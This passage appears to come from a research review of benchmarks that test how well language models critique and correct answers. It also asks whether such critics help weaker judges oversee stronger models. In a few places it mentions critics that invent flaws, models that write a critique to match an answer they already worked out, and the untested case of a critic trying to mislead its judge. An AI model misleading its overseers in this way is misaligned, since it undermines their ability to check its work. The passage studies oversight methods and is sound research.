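Lan and colleagues conclude that correction is easier than feedback or comparison. In the first version, the average marks were 7.12 for written corrections, 4.89 for feedback and 4.58 for comparisons. But the models wrote those corrections after reading the human-revised reference feedback, so someone else had already found the fault and usually suggested a fix. The models had the same help with the corrections behind the pass rates in the main results. In mathematics and code, whoever wrote the feedback had also seen the right answer.

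Lan and colleagues also tried corrections with the model's own feedback and with none. These are the pass rates in mathematics and code:

| Model | Human-revised feedback | Own feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 69.67 | 52.17 | 60.67 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.00 | 21.00 | 18.67 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 50.00 | 20.17 | 24.84 |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 54.67 | 7.83 | 14.83 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 43.34 | 14.00 | 14.34 |
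| Average of 15 models | 43.66 | 13.01 | 14.44 |

On average, models corrected more than three times as many answers with human-revised feedback as with their own, which was slightly worse than no feedback. Nine of the 15 models did better with no feedback than with their own, including GPT-4-turbo, which scored 8.5 points lower with its own. GPT-3.5-turbo trails GPT-4-turbo by only about 6 points in the main results, but by 42 when neither has any feedback.

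The headline figure therefore mostly measures whether a model can follow a good reviewer's instructions. This is useful when a person writes the feedback, but to improve its own answers, a model must also find the fault, and most of these models could not do that reliably in mathematics and code. The setting also makes correction easier because the answers all come from the low, medium and high groups, so the model has no correct answers to spoil, much as in Lin's oracle setting.

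The Llama-2 figures need extra caution. The main results give Llama-2-70B-Chat a pass rate of 42.34, but its scores on the four tasks in a more detailed table average only 6.67. The two smaller Llama-2 chat models have similar discrepancies, and the paper doesn't explain them.

On the language tasks, a model's own feedback did help a little. Corrections averaged 5.16 with no feedback, 5.48 with the model's own feedback and 7.12 with human-revised feedback, and GPT-4-turbo did best with its own. Models may find faults more easily in a summary or a chat reply than in a proof or a program. Some of the difference may also come from the marking, because GPT-4 marked these corrections, whereas answer keys and tests decided the results in mathematics and code. Harmlessness was the easiest task to correct, probably because most chat models have been trained to refuse harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat,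 one of the weakest critics in the study, averaged 8.60 on it, against GPT-4-turbo's 7.40.

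## Whether a good score means a useful critic for human oversight

A critic can correctly judge an answer wrong but blame the wrong step. Tang, Li and colleagues (*RealCritic*, 2025) checked how often this happens on Lin's benchmark. They collected critiques from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 100 of the benchmark's MATH problems, using the benchmark's own prompts. Graduate students in technical subjects then graded the critiques.

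| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

Lin's rule credits every critique with a right verdict, but about a third of the credited critiques (26.0 out of 81.3) were poor. These critiques either missed the real error in a wrong answer or claimed to find an error in a right answer while still calling it correct. Tang and colleagues say in their introduction that about 30% of low-quality critiques pass as high quality. The figure from their table is 86% (26.0 out of 30.1), and the 30% looks more like the share of all critiques that were poor.

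The sample is small. These percentages can't come from exactly 100 critiques, but they fit a sample of 123, in which 100 critiques had the right verdict and 32 of those were poor. With a sample that size, the true share of poor critiques among those with the right verdict could be anywhere from about 23% to 41%.

When the verdict was wrong, the graders marked a critique as poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict. A critic that missed the error in a wrong answer and called the answer correct would therefore have been graded "good". This makes the total of 69.9% too high, but it doesn't affect the finding about right verdicts.

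### Judging a critique by the correction

Tang and colleagues propose judging a critique by the correction it leads to. In their benchmark, RealCritic, a model checks a solution step by step, stops at the first error and rewrites the solution from there. The critique gets credit if the final answer is right. RealCritic contains 2,093 solutions to mathematics and science problems, about half of them right, so a model that copied every solution unchanged would score about 50%.

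All six models in the study beat that when they criticised other models' solutions, with averages from 55.1% for GPT-4o to 65.6% for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. When they criticised their own solutions, only o1-mini improved on its first answers, from 59.3% to 62.6%, while the other five scored 1.8 to 5.1 points lower.

The gain for o1-mini comes from two of the eight datasets, where its first answers were unusually inaccurate. On ARC (school science questions), it began at 68.1%, while every other model began at 86.7% or higher. On College Math, it began at 20.1%, while the others began at 40.1% or higher. Self-critique brought it roughly level with the others on both. It lost an average of 2.9 points on the remaining six datasets, so its overall gain is weak evidence that it was good at criticising itself.

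Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a model might skip the critique and solve the problem from scratch. They adjusted the prompt to discourage this and wrote an automatic check for it. When people reviewed 100 critiques, 98 followed the required format, so the researchers left the check out of the final benchmark. But a format check can't detect a model that works out the answer first and then writes a critique to match.

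Four of the six models scored lower when correcting someone else's solution than when answering the same questions from scratch. The mathematics version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 58.7% when correcting and 67.6% when answering from scratch.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran into a version of this problem in *DeepCritic*. They told a small DeepSeek reasoning model to stop at the first error, but it often carried on and gave the correct answer in its critique. The model revising the solution could then copy that answer, so they reported the DeepSeek model's results separately.

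Correction can also serve as a training signal. *RefCritic* (2025) rewarded critics when their feedback helped another model revise its answer. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, two of these critics raised the answering model's accuracy by 6.8% and 7.2%. The two critics also became better at judging solutions.

In a second paper, *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B on critiques it had written while it could see a correct solution. Without one, it tended to approve wrong steps, which they call "rubber-stamping". The training raised the share of RealCritic's wrong solutions that it corrected from 39.7% to 50.0%, close to o1-mini's 51.6%. On the original model's own solutions, accuracy after critique rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, still below the 64.0% the original model had scored in the first paper without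 self-critique.

### Asking where the error is

A simpler way to tie the verdict to the critique is to make the critic name the first faulty step. Yang and colleagues do this with the F1 score from ProcessBench, which balances accuracy on correct and wrong solutions. The critic gets credit for a wrong solution only if it identifies the first error. On PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions with human labels for each step, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 81.7% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 15.2% of the wrong ones, for an F1 of 25.6. Yang and colleagues trained this model as a critic and raised its average F1 over six test sets from 34.1 to 67.1, above GPT-4o's 58.2.

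A critic that finds the faulty step may still explain the error badly. Yang and colleagues print a critique of a solution to the problem of finding the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5. Step 3 of the solution claims that multiplying the remainders of two successive powers of 2 gives the remainder of the next power. This is false for the first two powers, 1 and 2, because their remainders multiply to 2, while the next power is 4. The trained critic flags step 3, but it approves the rule and objects to a conclusion that the step never draws.

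### Whether people judge better with a critique

A critique is useful for human oversight only if it improves someone's decision. Testing this requires comparing how well a person or a weaker model judges answers with and without the critique. The answers should come from a model stronger than the judge, because a judge who could check the work alone needs little help. The test should also count false alarms, which waste the judge's time and can lead to good work being rejected. Neither Lin's benchmark nor CriticEval tests whether critiques help such a judge. The closest is CriticEval's test of whether feedback helps a model revise.

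Researchers at OpenAI did test critiques on people. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues showed people summaries together with a model's critiques of them. This helped people find about 50% more flaws than they found unaided, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, trained partly on subtle bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted. Its critiques also helped people find flaws, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that critics like these can also invent problems.

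Finding more flaws is useful, but it doesn't show that people became better at deciding which answers to accept. Recchia and colleagues also point out that the 2022 tasks were fairly simple. Saunders's group found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so it isn't clear that critics will keep up with the answers they check.

### Errors that experts have marked

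FindTheFlaws is a group of five datasets for studying harder cases, covering medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts marked the errors in most of the flawed solutions, so the researchers could test a critic's verdict and its explanation separately. The table gives results in per cent for GPQA Diamond Plus, a set of graduate-level science questions. Experts tried to give its flawed solutions errors that would fool a non-expert.

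| Model | F1 for verdicts | Flawed solutions caught | Expert's error named | Right solutions called flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.0 | 92.1 | 65.4 | 41.9 |
| o3-mini | 69.5 | 95.8 | 61.8 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 74.9 | 41.0 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 68.1 | 31.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 95.8 | 53.4 | 62.3 |

The top three models have almost the same F1, but GPT-4o named the error the expert identified far less often than the other two, partly because it accepted more flawed solutions as correct. Among the flawed solutions it caught, it named the right error only about 55% of the time, against 71% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of these misses may be disagreements about where an error begins, since even a model that saw the correct solution beside the flawed one matched the expert in only 73.8% of cases.

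The false alarms are a bigger problem for a supervisor. Even the most lenient model called a third of the correct solutions flawed. The same models made the opposite mistake on medical exam questions, most of which the researchers had picked because GPT-4 got them wrong. They rejected at most 6.5% of the correct answers but accepted between 21% and 76% of the flawed ones. A false-alarm rate measured in one subject may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another. The doctors who served as a human baseline accepted 56% of the flawed answers, so an expert supervisor could have used help.

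Recchia and colleagues also tested whether programmers and language models could find the faults in explanations that correctly said whether a program worked but gave bad reasons. Programmers matched the reference notes in 26.4% of cases, and the best model, o3-mini, in 23.6%. The scores may be low partly because the same explanation can be open to several reasonable objections. Still, they suggest that a supervisor could easily miss the kind of poor critique that Tang and colleagues found behind a third of the correct verdicts.

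### Weaker judges and stronger critics

Elasky and colleagues tested directly whether a critic helps a weaker judge, although their judges were models, not people. A strong model wrote and defended an answer, and a second copy of that model acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also worked in a condition where it saw only the defence. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

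They measured the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for spotting right answers and the F1 for spotting wrong ones. A judge that called every answer wrong would score only about 34 on Lin's data.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
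| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the Qwen3.5-122B gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before. Further rounds of argument after the first critique changed few verdicts and brought no measurable gain.

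In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone, and the judge also checked the critic's points for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and its presence seems to have made the judge check less. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, but with one, it did so in only 16% to 31%. People might also check less when a critic sounds confident.

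The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Their critics were also free to argue for whatever they believed. In the successful pairs, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's own score, which is a good result if the critic is honest. The experiments don't show how judges would cope with a critic that was trying to mislead them.

A critique may be easier to check if it makes one narrow claim. Even if nobody can certify a 50-page proof, someone could check whether a particular counterexample refutes one of its lemmas. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to compare eight models in mathematics. A critic has to support its objection with something checkable, and a panel of other models votes on the objection. If the panel disagrees, people decide, looking only at the claim, its evidence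 and the debate over it. An answer counts as correct if no objection succeeds. The resulting scores correlated well with those from ordinary benchmarks. However, a wrong answer will pass if no critic finds the flaw.

### Weaker critics and stronger models

Lin's group found that some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model judged them itself. This would be useful for oversight, since people could use a small model they trust to check a larger one they don't. It might work because, as *AudioProcessBench* suggests, a model checking its own answer may rely on the same false assumption that led to its mistake, and a different model might not share that assumption.

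*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a weak critic can improve a strong model's answers, which Lin's comparison of verdicts couldn't show. The strong model answered, the weak one criticised the answer, and the strong one revised it. With Microsoft's Phi-4 as the strong model and a version about a quarter of its size as the critic, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a Qwen3 model went from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. Its critic could solve only 40% of the 60 itself.

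Jin and colleagues didn't have the strong model revise without a critique, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. They also reused critiques that had turned a right answer wrong, where they could find any. With 16 attempts per prompt, the model got at least one right answer on 88.0% of IFEval prompts with these critiques and on 77.8% with no critique, so the chance to revise probably matters more there than the critiques' content. On GPQA Diamond, the content seems to matter more. The same test gave 83.3% with the harmful critiques and 83.8% with none, but 90.4% when each answer got its own critique.

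They then trained strong models to answer as if they had received a helpful critique, using only critiques that led to a right answer. Selecting those critiques requires an answer key, which the supervisor of a stronger model may not have. Accuracy on a separate set of GPQA questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

Yang and colleagues make a cleaner comparison between two critics of the same size. Before revision, a model ten times larger than Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% on MATH. Revising its solutions with critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B lowered that score to 76.2%, while revising them with critiques from the trained version raised it to 82.0%. The trained critic was weak only in size, since it averaged 67.1 at finding errors, against 54.6 for the larger model. It had also learned partly from critiques the larger model wrote.

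This agrees with the debate results, where the critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting errors. It also limits what follows from Lin's finding, because a small model may need a lot of training before it has that advantage. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a trained 7-billion-parameter critic also improved a 72-billion-parameter model's answers, but less than it improved smaller models' answers.
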